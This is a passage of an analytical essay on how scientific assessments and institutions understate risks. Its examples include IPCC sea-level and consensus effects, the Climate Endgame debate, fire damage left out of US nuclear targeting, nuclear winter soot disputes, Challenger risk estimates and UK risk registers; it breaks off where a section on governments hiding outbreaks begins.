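Brysse and colleagues interviewed scientists who had worked on ozone and on ice. Jonathan Shanklin, who co-discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that scientists' best guesses for many of the IPCC's scenarios "were actually worse than those in the report". If he was right, the IPCC's authors were underreporting. Neil Harris, who contributed to two IPCC reports, thought that every report had underemphasised the extreme possibilities. He traced some of this caution to the attacks on Ben Santer, lead author of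 the 1995 chapter that attributed warming to human activity.

These are the impressions of two well-placed people. The later survey of IPCC authors by Wynes and colleagues found little sign that they were hiding alarm about temperature, but it doesn't establish whether the same is true of ice sheets, about which experts disagree much more.

### The missing ice

If the West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrated, it could raise sea level by 3 to 6 m over a few centuries to a few millennia. While the IPCC was preparing its 2007 report, satellites and field teams found parts of the ice sheet changing much faster than the models allowed. The scientists writing the report knew that the models handled ice flow badly, and they had at least four ways to deal with the problem.

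The IPCC's 2007 report projected that sea level would rise 0.18 to 0.59 m by 2100. This range included a small allowance for ice sheets continuing to flow at about their recent rate, but left out faster flow, which the available models could not predict reliably. The report explained the omission in its text. It could instead have used the models and added warnings, or gathered several rough estimates made by simpler methods and discussed how far to trust each one. It could also have kept the omission and described the range as a probable lower bound. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates as high as 2 m.

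Several authors told the interviewers that this was the best judgment possible at the time. Their case was reasonable, because the rough methods were new and had not yet been peer reviewed. The option of presenting the figure as a lower bound is harder to dismiss, because it needed no new science and readers would have known that the figure was more likely to be too low than too high. Planners need a number to choose the height of a sea wall, and the IPCC's only number for 2100 left out the process that worried the specialists most.

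### How agreement narrows a range

Some of the same researchers later studied scientific assessments of acid rain, ozone and the ice sheet for the book *Discerning Experts*. In Scientific American's *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change*, they say that scientists feel they need to speak with one voice. Scientists worry that officials will mistake disagreement for ignorance and use it as an excuse to do nothing, so they look for statements everyone can sign. Suppose most of them think an answer lies between 1 and 10, but a few think it could be as high as 100. Everyone agrees it could be between 1 and 10, so that becomes the consensus.

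Suppose ten experts are writing a consensus statement. Nine expect a value of 5, and the tenth gives a 20% chance of 100 and otherwise also expects 5. Weighting their views equally gives a 2% chance of 100 and a 98% chance of 5, for a mean of 6.9. But the figure all ten will sign is 5, so their statement leaves out the chance of 100.

That statement describes the most likely outcome fairly but understates the expected damage. Suppose damage rises with the square of the value, so that a value of 100 causes 400 times as much damage as a value of 5. The agreed figure then implies 25 units of damage, while the ten experts' pooled beliefs imply an expected 224.5, about nine times as much.

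Consensus would also remove an unusually hopeful view. If the tenth expert had instead given a 20% chance of zero, the agreed statement would again say 5. But leaving out that view would shift the pooled mean by only 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the alarmed one. Many dangers have a floor near zero and no obvious ceiling, so a procedure that treats both kinds of dissent alike can still produce estimates that are too low, even if nobody involved dislikes drama.

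The tenth expert may be wrong, and equal weights would give a crank as much influence as a specialist. But she may also be the only one of the ten who has worked on the ice, and a reader who sees only the number 5 can't tell whether she is mistaken or better informed.

In the 2007 debate, likewise, some experts thought the West Antarctic ice sheet might disintegrate fairly soon, some thought it would take a very long time, and others thought the data too poor to estimate the short-term risk. They could all accept that a warming world would probably lose the ice sheet in the long run, so they reported that. Universities reward researchers who contradict a famous colleague, but assessment writers have to agree on a text by a deadline. *Discerning Experts* found no fraud or deliberate distortion, and it doesn't claim that consensus always lowers estimates.

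### How the projections turned out

Brysse and colleagues relied on several earlier comparisons between climate projections and observations.

| Projection | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC 1990, temperature and sea level | Both rose less than projected | Too high |
| Next three IPCC reports, temperature | Broadly in line, taken together | None clear |
| IPCC 2001, sea level to rise by less than 2 mm a year | Rose 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 | Too low |
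| Models in the IPCC's 2007 report, summer Arctic sea ice | Shrank faster than in any model, with record lows in 2007 and 2012 | Too low |

The sea-level error was more than 50%, but it came to roughly 2 cm over 13 years. The overall pattern is also weaker than it first appears. Of the first three IPCC reports, two projected too little sea-level rise and the 1990 report projected too much. If each report had been equally likely to be too high or too low, there would have been a 50% chance of at least two being too low. The comparisons also used many of the same measurements, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. On hurricanes, the IPCC made a slightly stronger claim about the most intense storms than a later panel of ten experts.

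Some later findings support the critics. In 2019 the *Discerning Experts* researchers pointed to a correction of old ocean measurements, which implied the seas had warmed about 0.1 °C more than scientists had thought. In the one place where anyone had carefully measured the underwater melting of glacier ice, it was up to 100 times faster than theory predicted. The researchers also thought the 2007 report's ice estimates were almost certainly too low.

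Other evidence has made one alarming possibility look less likely. A 2005 modelling experiment gave a probability of nearly 5% that climate sensitivity exceeds 8 °C. Brysse and colleagues noted that the IPCC had hardly pursued the implications, and suggested that scientists might be anchoring on the familiar figure of 3 °C. But *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather 2026) uses a range, matching the IPCC's 2021 assessment, in which values above 5.1 °C have only a 5% chance. Whatever caused it, the lack of interest in 8 °C now looks like sound judgment.

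### How often reports mention severe warming

The bias could also affect what scientists study and discuss. The text searches by Jehn and colleagues showed that IPCC reports mention warming of 3 °C or more much less often than its probability would suggest, at least if carbon dioxide reaches 700 parts per million. At that concentration, 3 °C is the most probable value, but it received under 3% of the mentions, while 1.5 °C received more than half.

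The true gap at high temperatures may be wider than the counts suggest. When the researchers checked mentions of 5 °C to 10 °C by hand, many were not about future global warming. The IPCC's 2014 report on impacts mentioned 8 °C three times, but one mention was about local warming in the Arctic and another was about the best water temperature for salmon. By the sixth assessment, only 14% of the temperatures mentioned were above 2 °C, according to the later count by Jehn and colleagues.

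Jehn and colleagues list least drama and consensus writing among the possible causes, but they say the most obvious cause is that researchers answered the questions policymakers asked. Governments adopted 2 °C as a goal in 2010, added the hope of 1.5 °C in the Paris Agreement of 2015, and then asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5 °C. This can leave severe warming underexamined even if researchers are not reluctant to alarm anyone.

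### The dispute over *Climate Endgame*

*Climate Endgame*, by Kemp and colleagues, argues that scientists neglect climate catastrophe. It cites a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, of which only 189 (9%) had a dedicated discussion of more extreme effects such as famine, conflict or mass migration. It also cites the 14 special reports the IPCC had published, none of which was on extreme or catastrophic climate change. Some sensible ways of choosing a policy, such as picking the one whose worst outcome is least bad, cannot work if nobody has studied the worst outcomes.

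The main fear in "Climate Endgame" is that climate damage could combine with other disasters. Warming might set off a war, spread a disease, cause food and financial crises at the same time, or leave countries too weak to recover from a nuclear war. As an illustration, the paper estimates that about 2 billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C by 2070. About 30 million do now, mostly in the Sahara and along the Gulf coast.

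Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie, in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that researchers should study catastrophe but denied that they neglect it. They counted mentions of emissions scenarios instead of temperatures, and found that the two most extreme scenarios, RCP8.5 and its successor SSP5-8.5, made up about half of all scenario mentions in the IPCC's two latest reports on impacts. Pielke's longer essay, *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?*, estimated that researchers were publishing 20 studies a day that used these two scenarios.

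Both counts can be right. A paper on wheat yields under RCP8.5 may never mention "4 °C", so a search for scenarios would find it but a search for temperatures would miss it. But studying catastrophe also means asking whether the lost harvests would lead to export bans, hunger and war. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) make a similar point in *Reply to Burgess et al*. An emissions scenario describes only what people put into the air, and even modest warming could be catastrophic if societies are fragile or respond badly. Their argument is stronger on this point, because researchers can write thousands of papers on a hot planet and barely study how a crisis spreads from one country to the next.

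Burgess and colleagues have a stronger argument about emissions. The figure of 2 billion people came from the SSP3-7.0 pathway, which they consider implausible because it assumes heavy coal use and no climate policy in 2100. Warming in that pathway reaches 2.8 °C by about 2070. Hausfather calculates that if governments kept their 2025 policies unchanged, the world would not pass 3 °C until about 2110.

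Kemp and colleagues divided climate risk into five layers: emissions, the Earth's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies and the way people react. They wrote that even if each layer had a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the overall chance of catastrophe would be 5%. Pielke called this a simple mistake and instead multiplied the five 1% risks together, which gave 1 in 10 billion.

The two calculations make different assumptions. If a failure in *any* layer is enough for catastrophe, the probability is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. If *all five* must fail, it is 0.01⁵, which is Pielke's figure. Neither assumption is very realistic. High emissions alone would not be catastrophic if the climate responded weakly and societies coped well, but a catastrophe would hardly require every layer to fail. If any two failures were enough, the probability would be about 1 in 1,000. All three figures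 assume that the layers are independent, but Kemp and colleagues say they are not. A food crisis, for example, makes a war more likely. Because the 1% was only an illustration, none of these figures estimates the actual risk. They show how much the result depends on assumptions about how the layers combine.

Pielke had a stronger objection to the warming range of 2.1 to 3.9 °C by 2100, which Kemp and colleagues had cited as the current trajectory. The range came from a study whose emissions data stopped in 2015, and newer work put the top at 2.9 °C. However, 3.9 °C is still the upper end of Hausfather's 5–95% range for policies frozen at 2025 levels. His median is 2.9 °C, but the climate may respond more strongly than expected.

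Burgess and colleagues worry about how people react when they expect the worst. They connect exaggerated forecasts of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s with forced sterilisation and China's one-child policy, and they cite an international survey in which 45% of young people said that thoughts of climate change harmed their daily lives. Kemp and colleagues answer that democracies need honest information and that soothing falsehoods also lead to dangerous policies. The history is a good reason not to overstate a danger but a weaker reason to study it less, since careful research can also show that a feared outcome is unlikely.

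### The retirement of the highest emissions scenario

In April 2026 the scientists who design the shared scenarios for climate models replaced the old set. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, judged that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible", because renewable energy has become cheaper, countries have adopted climate policies and emissions have grown more slowly than in the scenario. Their new high scenario uses the highest emissions they consider plausible if governments roll back today's policies.

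Hausfather ran the top scenario of each generation through the same simple climate model. The three older ones produced between 4.6 and 4.9 °C of warming in 2100. The new one produced 3.3 °C, with a range of 2.6 to 4.4 °C, and has about half the cumulative carbon dioxide emissions of SSP5-8.5. He estimates that about 0.7 °C of the roughly 1.7 °C gap between SSP5-8.5 and current policies reflects real progress. The rest arises because the old scenario was never very likely.

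This counts against a broad version of the least-drama hypothesis. If scientists avoided drama in all their choices, researchers who study impacts would not have made the most extreme pathway their favourite. They may have had a technical reason for using it, since strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation, but their readers still saw many results for a future that was unlikely from the start. Brysse and colleagues had counted emissions as another case of underestimation, because emissions in the 2000s were following the top scenarios of the time.

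The lowest-emission main pathway in the old set, SSP1-1.9, was wrong too, because it assumed that emissions would fall rapidly from 2020 and they did not. It allowed about 110 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2024 and 2100, while its replacement allows 310 billion. The designers now consider it practically unavoidable that warming will pass 1.5 °C, at least for a time.

The reaction to the change illustrates why a scientist might dread having sounded too alarming. President Trump claimed in a post that a United Nations climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!", according to Hausfather, Peters and Forster in *On the death of RCP8.5*. The IPCC had to explain that it had not written the paper and did not own the scenarios. The low pathway had been too optimistic, but that error drew no similar post from a president.

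### Rival explanations

Model lag may explain more of the record of low projections than erring on the side of least drama does. Scientists build and test models on past observations, so their projections tend to fall behind when a trend speeds up. Suppose the rate of sea-level rise grows by 0.1 mm a year every year. The average rate over the past 20 years will then be about 1 mm a year below today's rate, and a forecaster who extends that average will project too little rise even if she isn't cautious. Brysse and colleagues accept that the climate's non-linear behaviour could make predictions lag in this way.

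If scientists avoid drama, they should underestimate alarming changes in particular, but if their models lag behind events, they should underestimate all fast changes, including welcome ones. The scenarios with the highest emissions did not allow for one such welcome change, the rapid fall in the cost of solar panels, wind turbines and batteries. Lagging models can therefore explain both sea-level projections that were too low and emissions scenarios that were too high. They can't explain why, as Shanklin claims, scientists privately expected worse than they published.

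Fear of being called alarmist is harder to separate from least drama, because both lead scientists to understate risks. Brysse and colleagues doubt that fear is the main cause. The harshest attacks came in the United States, while the IPCC draws its authors from all over the world, and the understatement began before some of the best-known attacks. But an author in Norway or India can read about what happened to Santer, and Harris thought that the example had made his colleagues more careful. Anonymous surveys could help separate the two causes. Scientists who fear attack should give higher estimates when they can't be identified, while those who have absorbed the norm of restraint should give the same low estimates, because they believe them.

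The choice of cases is also a problem. Arctic ozone, West Antarctica and the dinosaurs are memorable because the dramatic possibility was real, or at least might have been. Nobody has made a matching list of dramatic claims that scientists rightly doubted. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons cover only a small part of all climate projections, and that several causes probably contributed to each error. A better test would be to send reviewers two versions of a study with the same method, one with an alarming result and one with a reassuring result, and see which they criticise more.

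On present evidence, the narrowing effect of consensus is the most convincing part of the argument. It follows from arithmetic whenever a few experts see a small chance of something much worse, and the 2007 report is a documented example. Scientists may also have a general distaste for drama, but lag, government demands and bad luck could have produced much of the same record.

### Reporting unlikely outcomes separately

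One remedy is to stop forcing the whole range into a single statement. The ten experts could write that they all consider 5 the most likely value but one of them sees a 20% chance of 100, and then give her reasons. Similarly, the researchers in Scientific American recommend that assessments treat consensus as a possible result instead of a goal, and explain any serious disagreement that remains.

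In 2021 the IPCC gave its main projections for sea level and added that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 m by 2100 under very high emissions, because scientists understand the ice sheets too poorly. This clearly improved on the 2007 report, because planners can now find a number for the severe case. But the number was for SSP5-8.5, the emissions pathway that scenario designers have since abandoned. Planners who hear that the pathway is implausible may also discard the warning about ice, although much of the uncertainty about the ice would remain under lower emissions.

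Separate reporting can also fail when readers mistake a worst case for a forecast, as many came to do with RCP8.5. Probabilities might have prevented this, but Van Vuuren and colleagues give none for the new scenarios, because such figures rest on subjective judgments that researchers don't widely share. They say only that they expect people to consider the extremes less likely than the middle. They also admit that plausibility is a matter of judgment. A critic writing for AEI, a Washington think tank, objected to an earlier draft because nobody had formally assessed whether the "highest plausible" scenario was plausible.

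Separate reporting also depends on existing research. In its sixth assessment, the IPCC identified 15 parts of the climate system that might change abruptly, but according to Kemp and colleagues it found very few publications on catastrophic scenarios to assess. They want the IPCC to widen a proposed special report on tipping points to cover catastrophic climate change as a whole, partly because its report on 1.5 °C of warming prompted so much new research.

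It is much less clear whether separate reporting has changed any decisions. *Discerning Experts* called for more study of how policymakers interpret assessments, which is the evidence needed to find out. Meanwhile, scientists can give probabilities for the part of the problem they can calculate. Hausfather puts the chance of reaching 4 °C at about 3% by 2100 if policies stay as they are, and at 25% by 2150 if emissions continue. Those figures take the emissions as given, so they avoid the question that Van Vuuren and colleagues would not answer. An official can weigh a 3% chance of that warming against the cost of preparing for it.

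## How organisations leave out what they cannot calculate or were not asked to assess

The IPCC left faster ice flow out of its 2007 sea-level range because its models could not predict it. American nuclear planners left out fire damage for about half a century for much the same reason. They could calculate blast damage but believed they could not calculate fire damage, so they counted only the blast, even though they all knew that Hiroshima had burned.

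### How fire dropped out of nuclear war plans

Lynn Eden, a researcher at Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), reconstructed this history from declassified documents and interviews in a 2004 book. CISAC's summary of the book, *Whole World on Fire*, traces the omission to the US Air Force's doctrine of precision bombing. A planner who wants to destroy a particular factory needs to know whether its walls will fall. Engineers can predict this for blast by measuring the pressure that brings down each type of building and calculating how far from the explosion that pressure reaches.

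The doctrine influenced what evidence people collected. After the war, US survey teams in Hiroshima and Nagasaki had instructions to measure blast damage. *Book Review on Fire* (Brode, 2005), an exchange of letters in *Physics Today* about Eden's book, reports that some surveyors were annoyed that fire damage got in the way. Harold Brode, a physicist who spent the first decades of his career studying nuclear blast, recalls that civil engineers who understood how structures respond to shock helped develop the targeting method, but no comparable fire experts did.

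Nuclear testing then drew attention further away from fire. Lewis (2005), who had worked on weapons effects since 1951, explains that engineers ran ignition experiments separately so that heat and blast would not interact. Most of the structures they tested were theoretical models, unlike real Japanese buildings. As test results replaced the data from Japan, Lewis writes, the fire damage "faded in importance".

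Research on nuclear blast produced good predictions, which planners built into the formulas they used to match weapons to targets. Fire depends on the season, the wind and how far heat travels through the air that day, so officials decided it was too variable to include. Eden argues that this judgment came from institutional inertia rather than research. Few people studied fire because it seemed unpredictable, and the lack of research was part of the reason it continued to seem that way.

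*The Physical Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use*, a review by the defence analysts Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich (2015), says that damage calculations never included fire or electromagnetic pulse (a burst of energy that can disable electronics) because both were difficult to quantify. Research on all weapons effects accounted for less than 0.5% of the cost of the US nuclear programme.

The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion shows how a danger can go unexamined because assessing it is nobody's job. In 1962, the pulse from a nuclear test 400 km above the Pacific put out some street lights in Honolulu, 800 nautical miles away. Over the next two decades, the Defense Nuclear Agency learned how to protect important military equipment from the pulse. Nobody made a comparable effort for civilian systems such as the power grid until 2001, when Congress set up a commission that covered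 both military and civilian systems.

### A cautious estimate for the wrong purpose

Leaving out fire damage can be a cautious choice for a planner ordered to make sure a target is destroyed, because he then counts only the damage he can rely on. The same choice is reckless in an estimate of what a nuclear war would do to people, because it leaves out harm that would probably happen. The planners' figures were lower bounds, and they became misleading when anyone used them as forecasts.

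Eden estimates that the true lethality could be two to five times what the official models predicted. Her main example is a 300-kiloton weapon exploding over the Pentagon. According to Atomic Archive's review of *Whole World on Fire* (2005), fire would engulf 45 to 60 square miles, a circle with a radius of about four miles.

According to Eden, underestimating the damage from each weapon also led the government to build too many. Suppose a planner has to destroy 300 square kilometres of industry and believes that each weapon destroys 50, so he asks for six. If each weapon actually destroys 150 once fire is included, two would have been enough, and an attack with all six could destroy up to three times as much as he told the president. Fire does little to missile silos, which the Air Force favoured as targets, so leaving it out mattered less for that part of the plan.

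### How fire prediction was nearly adopted

In the 1980s Brode led a group of government contractors that used the physics of fire to build a model for predicting damage. The group showed that planners could add fire to their existing calculations, and won support inside the government. According to CISAC's summary, fire predictions nearly became part of war planning in the early 1990s.

Officials kept putting the change off. They asked whether the difference in damage was worth the time and expense, and they wanted another year of work. Vice Admiral Michael Colley told Eden that the planned attack was devastating enough without fire. "Fire is gravy," he said. His argument would be sound if counting fire could not have changed any decision, but planners who counted it might have needed fewer weapons. Eden attributes the failure to mundane rather than scientific causes.

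In CISAC's *Underestimating nuclear weapons' effects can cause tragic repetition of past errors*, an abstract of a later article, Eden concludes that physicists' understanding of fire is not enough, because someone also has to put that knowledge into the algorithms war planners use. A government can therefore employ people who know the right answer and still act on a calculation that leaves it out.

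### Objections to Eden's account

The physicist Peter Zimmerman (2005) attacked *Whole World on Fire* in a review, accusing Eden of seeing a conspiracy where there was only "government at work as usual". Eden (2005) replied in *Book Review on Fire* that she had argued against a conspiracy. Brode and Lewis, who had both worked inside the system, agreed that there was none, and Lewis described the culture as a sort of "group-think". Zimmerman later conceded that perhaps he should not have said Eden saw a conspiracy.

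His technical objection was that Eden set her explosion too low, at 1,500 feet. Two nuclear explosions have comparable blast effects if their heights are proportional to the cube roots of their yields. Eden's 300-kiloton weapon was 20 times as powerful as the 15-kiloton Hiroshima bomb, which exploded at about 1,800 feet. The cube root of 20 is about 2.7, so the matching height is close to 5,000 feet. A lower explosion damages a smaller area by blast, which makes fire look more important by comparison.

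Brode answered that 1,500 feet was a reasonable height for attacking the Pentagon, which has several levels underground. If Zimmerman is right, Eden's example exaggerates the gap between fire and blast, but planners could still have been wrong to count fire damage as zero. Zimmerman's own rule of thumb was that blast dominates up to perhaps 100 kilotons and that larger weapons are useful mainly for starting fires. By that rule, fire is the main effect of the weapon in Eden's example.

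The two sides also disagreed about Hiroshima. Zimmerman said the survey's maps showed that blast destroyed a far larger area than fire did. Brode said a recent review of the damage confirmed that fire was prevalent and matched modern predictions.

Zimmerman argued more convincingly that nobody had reliable methods for calculating mass fires until the 1980s, and that some inertia protects science from unproven theories. That is a fair defence of a planner in 1950. But Eden quotes Brode as saying that fire predictions could have been included in the calculations in 1948, 1954 or 1958, and Brode thought early planning might have been different if as much effort had gone into studying fire as blast. Both men may be right, since methods are seldom developed when nobody funds the work. Zimmerman also noted that every weapon was precious until the 1970s, which was a reason to count all the damage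 each one would do.

Brode was not neutral, because the book describes officials failing to adopt his model. Even so, Zimmerman (2005), in *Book Review on Fire*, largely agreed with Eden on the main point. He accepted that the engineers in her civilian examples, such as the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, had learned quickly from failure, whereas in her account the officials who planned nuclear targets kept their old methods for half a century, even after they received better information. The engineers could learn from a collapsed bridge, but no one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the planners have had no comparable event to learn from.

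### The dispute over smoke

The disagreement about nuclear winter also centres on burning cities. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that researchers' views have generally divided by employer. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly found that a nuclear war would probably cause severe cooling. Their critics have mostly worked at laboratories such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which design nuclear weapons for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA).

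Ross, a historian, suspects that institutional interest explains much of this. Many university scientists believe that a country that launched a successful first strike would ruin its own climate and harvests, an outcome they call "self-assured destruction". If they are right, a first strike is a poor threat. The weapons laboratories benefit when the government wants the capacity to make that threat. Ross also complains that the laboratories' scientists don't collaborate with university researchers, who learn about their work from conferences and publications.

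The laboratories have a serious technical case. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2018), from Los Alamos, simulated a war in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton weapons. The university group that modelled this war in 2007 had started its simulation with 5 million tonnes of soot already in the upper part of the lower atmosphere. The Los Alamos team simulated the fires themselves, which produced about 3.7 million tonnes. Only 0.20 to 0.24 million tonnes, roughly 6%, rose above 12 km, where rain would no longer wash it out. None of the team's simulations produced a nuclear winter.

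The team also ran its climate model with the university group's figure of 5 million tonnes of soot, and the simulated planet cooled by up to 2 °C, broadly as earlier work had found. So the two sides largely agree about the effects of soot high in the atmosphere but disagree about how much would get there.

Alan Robock and his colleagues objected that the simulation was too short, and that the simulated city had too little fuel and too much wind. They also objected that it left out the heat released when water vapour condenses into cloud, which makes a plume rise further. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), the Los Alamos team reported new runs with different amounts of fuel, pointed out that the simulated winds were below the limit for a firestorm, and accepted that the effect of clouds needed more work. Tarshish and Romps later concluded that researchers should not use dry simulations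 to study how high firestorm smoke rises, which weakens the Los Alamos result.

A study from Livermore does not fit a simple division between laboratories and universities. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues, 2020) modelled the same war with different amounts of burning material. With 10 kg per square metre, rain soon removed the soot and the average global climate did not change. With 160 kg per square metre and fires like past urban firestorms, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface for about 4 years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations.

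Much therefore depends on the amount of burnable material in a city. The table compares the two Livermore cases with estimates collected in the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025).

| City or assumption | Burnable material, kg per square metre |
|---|---|
| Livermore, low case | 10 |
| US urban areas, 1991 estimate | 14–21 |
| Carl Sagan's group in 1983, suburbs | 30 |
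| Hiroshima | 39 |
| Carl Sagan's group in 1983, city centres | 100 |
| Hamburg in the Second World War | 146–195 |
| Livermore, high case | 160 |

An average American city today resembles the case with no global effect, while wartime Hamburg resembles the case with cooling. But city centres are denser than the average, and the war in question would burn cities in India and Pakistan. Surveys there have covered small numbers of buildings, and they measured the buildings' contents but not the open space between them.

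Fire researchers have a rule that a firestorm needs at least 39 kg of fuel per square metre, light winds and about half the buildings alight at once. The fuel figure is the estimate for Hiroshima, so nobody knows whether a city with slightly less fuel would also produce a firestorm. The Academies' committee knew of no climate study that had applied these criteria. Most studies assume that every explosion starts a firestorm, which tends to make their estimates too high. But recent models suggest that sunlight can also warm the smoke from weaker fires and lift it into the stratosphere.

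### Whether interest explains the split

The influence of institutional interest remains a hypothesis. If it led laboratory scientists to play down cooling whatever the evidence, Livermore would probably not have published its high-fuel result. Interest could still have a less direct influence on which cities a team simulates or which result it puts in the abstract. Los Alamos based its fires on a generic American suburb, which gave low fuel. But that choice may also reflect the data available, since researchers had better data on American suburbs than on Lahore.

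Ross acknowledges that university scientists did not start out politically neutral either. A researcher who hopes to discredit first strikes may be slow to question the assumption that every bomb starts a firestorm. One of Ross's examples is a remark by the Los Alamos scientist Manvendra Dubey, who told the Academies' committee in 2023 that researchers should be "very even handed" about nuclear war. Ross takes this to mean that moderate estimates are preferable to severe ones, but Dubey did not say so, which makes the example weaker than Ross suggests.

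Eden's account suggests another explanation, in which neither side need be biased towards an answer. Weapons laboratories have detailed models of explosions and fires, while the university groups came to the subject from atmospheric science. Each side may trust the part of the problem it can calculate and simplify the rest. If expertise is the cause, the teams' results should converge when they all use the same cities, weather and fuel, whereas if interest is the cause, each side should keep finding reasons to reject the shared assumptions.

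### What the 2025 assessment left out

Climate scientists routinely run many models on identical inputs to find out why the results differ, and the National Academies' report recommends that US agencies do the same for nuclear war. The committee offered four starting scenarios, with 1, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads. It found that scientists understand the climate's response to soot fairly well but know much less about how cities burn, how ecosystems would react to sudden cooling and what people would do.

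Some of the committee's findings imply that older estimates were too high. Many studies assumed wars with tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than exist now, and some assumed that a country would fire its whole arsenal. The committee thought a country would be more likely to fire about half. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the committee, when it presented the report, urged researchers to concentrate less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes.

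The report does not say how many degrees a given war would cool the Earth, because the committee did no modelling of its own and did not connect its scenarios to their consequences. It also left out the effects of radioactive fallout, because its instructions from the government excluded them. This is a legitimate way to divide up work, and the report states the exclusion openly. But an official who adds up the harms in the report will get a total that omits fallout, just as the old damage estimates presidents read omitted fire.

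The Defense Department's own assessments have been narrower still. Ross writes that they covered only the "prompt military effects" of nuclear weapons, such as blast and local fallout. The NNSA, which runs the weapons laboratories, paid for the Academies' study, which is a reason to check whether the committee favoured the laboratories. But the committee heard from scientists on both sides and generally avoided deciding which side was right. As a result, readers can mistake its careful list of uncertainties for a finding that there is little to fear. The committee observed that policymakers most need answers on the subjects where uncertainty is greatest.

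### When an estimate passes through a hierarchy

Even when an organisation calculates a risk, the figure may not reach the person who decides. In January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the investigating commission, wrote in an appendix to its report that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle far lower than working engineers did. He also criticised the agency for treating earlier flights that had survived damaged seals as evidence that the seals were safe, the near-miss error that psychologists later found among NASA staff.

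The shuttle's later record supports the engineers. The fleet flew 135 times and lost two vehicles, *Challenger* and *Columbia*. If the risk had been 1 in 1,000 per flight, the chance of losing two or more would have been below 1%.

An estimate of risk can shrink a great deal as it moves up an organisation, even if nobody tells a serious lie. Suppose an engineer puts the risk that a vehicle will fail at 1 in 100 but admits that it could be half that. Her supervisor passes on the lower figure because he can defend it and it causes less trouble. If he and the three managers above him each halve the figure they receive, the director hears 1 in 1,600. The number can also disappear altogether if people at each level are asked only whether the vehicle is ready to fly. If all four answer yes, the director may think there is almost no risk, although the engineer still puts it at 1 in 100.

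Feynman's contrast fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, because he compared what people at different levels believed and did not trace a single figure up through the organisation. Managers may have started from their own assumptions about how reliable the shuttle had to be, and never used the engineers' estimates. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Sending the director the engineer's original range along with the summary would help if supervisors trim the figures, but not if the director has already decided what the answer should be.

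Whether risk estimates grow or shrink as they pass up an organisation depends on what happens to the people who turn out to be wrong. In an agency that punishes people for unwelcome surprises, each level may add a safety margin. If four levels each doubled the estimate, 1 in 100 would become 16 in 100.

### What a national risk register can miss

Governments make the largest lists of dangers, and the design of a list can hide some of them. The British government prepares a classified risk assessment and publishes a shorter version, the National Risk Register. For each hazard, officials choose a reasonable worst case, a severe but plausible scenario to plan for. They then judge how likely it is within a set period and how much harm it would do.

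An assessment can miss a growing danger if that period is too short. Suppose a hazard poses no risk for five years and then has a 3% chance of striking every year, and a defence against it takes ten years to build. An assessment that looks two years ahead will first include the hazard at the start of year 5. If work begins at once, the country will still face the hazard unprotected for nine years, with a 24% chance of disaster in that time. The period needs to be at least as long as the preparations take. A short period is enough for deciding how many ambulances to have ready next winter. In 2021 a House of Lords committee on risk planning criticised the government for not looking far enough ahead, and the government has since lengthened the period for accidents and natural hazards.

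Assessing a hazard by a single worst case can also understate it, because one scenario cannot represent both the likely outcome and the most severe. Suppose the next epidemic has a 90% chance of killing 1,000 people, a 9% chance of killing 100,000 and a 1% chance of killing 2 million. Officials might reasonably reject the last case as too unlikely and plan for 100,000 deaths. But the case they rejected accounts for 20,000 of the 29,900 expected deaths, or about two-thirds. If they choose it instead, its low probability may push the whole hazard down their list of priorities.

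The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, in July 2024, that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials had planned mainly for influenza and had thought more about coping with widespread illness than about stopping its spread. Planning for a deadlier influenza would have left the same gap, because officials needed to consider a disease that called for a different response. The Inquiry recommended that governments in the UK assess a wider range of scenarios instead of relying on single worst cases. The Inquiry had the benefit of hindsight. Influenza had caused most of the previous century's pandemics, so it was a sensible choice for officials who could pick only one scenario.

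Listing hazards separately can hide the worst outcomes even if every entry is correct. Suppose a severe cold spell and a long power cut each have a 10% chance of happening. Alone, the cold would kill 2,000 people and the power cut 1,000, so adding the two entries gives 300 expected deaths. But if the cold causes the power cut half the time, and the two together would kill 50,000, the chance of both is 5% and the expected toll is 2,650, almost nine times as high. The Lords committee and the Inquiry both criticised the government for paying too little attention to how risks combine.

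Officials can plan for consequences that many hazards share, such as a long power cut. A hospital with enough generator fuel for a month is better off whether the cause is a storm or a nuclear explosion in space. Officials can't plan for every combination of hazards separately, because 100 hazards make 4,950 pairs, even before counting groups of three.

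## How governments and companies delay or withhold alarming findings

An organisation that has calculated a danger correctly still has to decide whom to tell. If it reports the danger, it usually suffers at once, through lost trade, a closed plant or a political row, while most of the benefit goes to other people, who may never learn that they were at risk. People who believe their own figures can therefore have good reason to keep quiet, which makes this a cause of underreporting rather than underestimation. Economists have analysed this choice for governments that discover a disease outbreak.

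### Why a government might hide an outbreak

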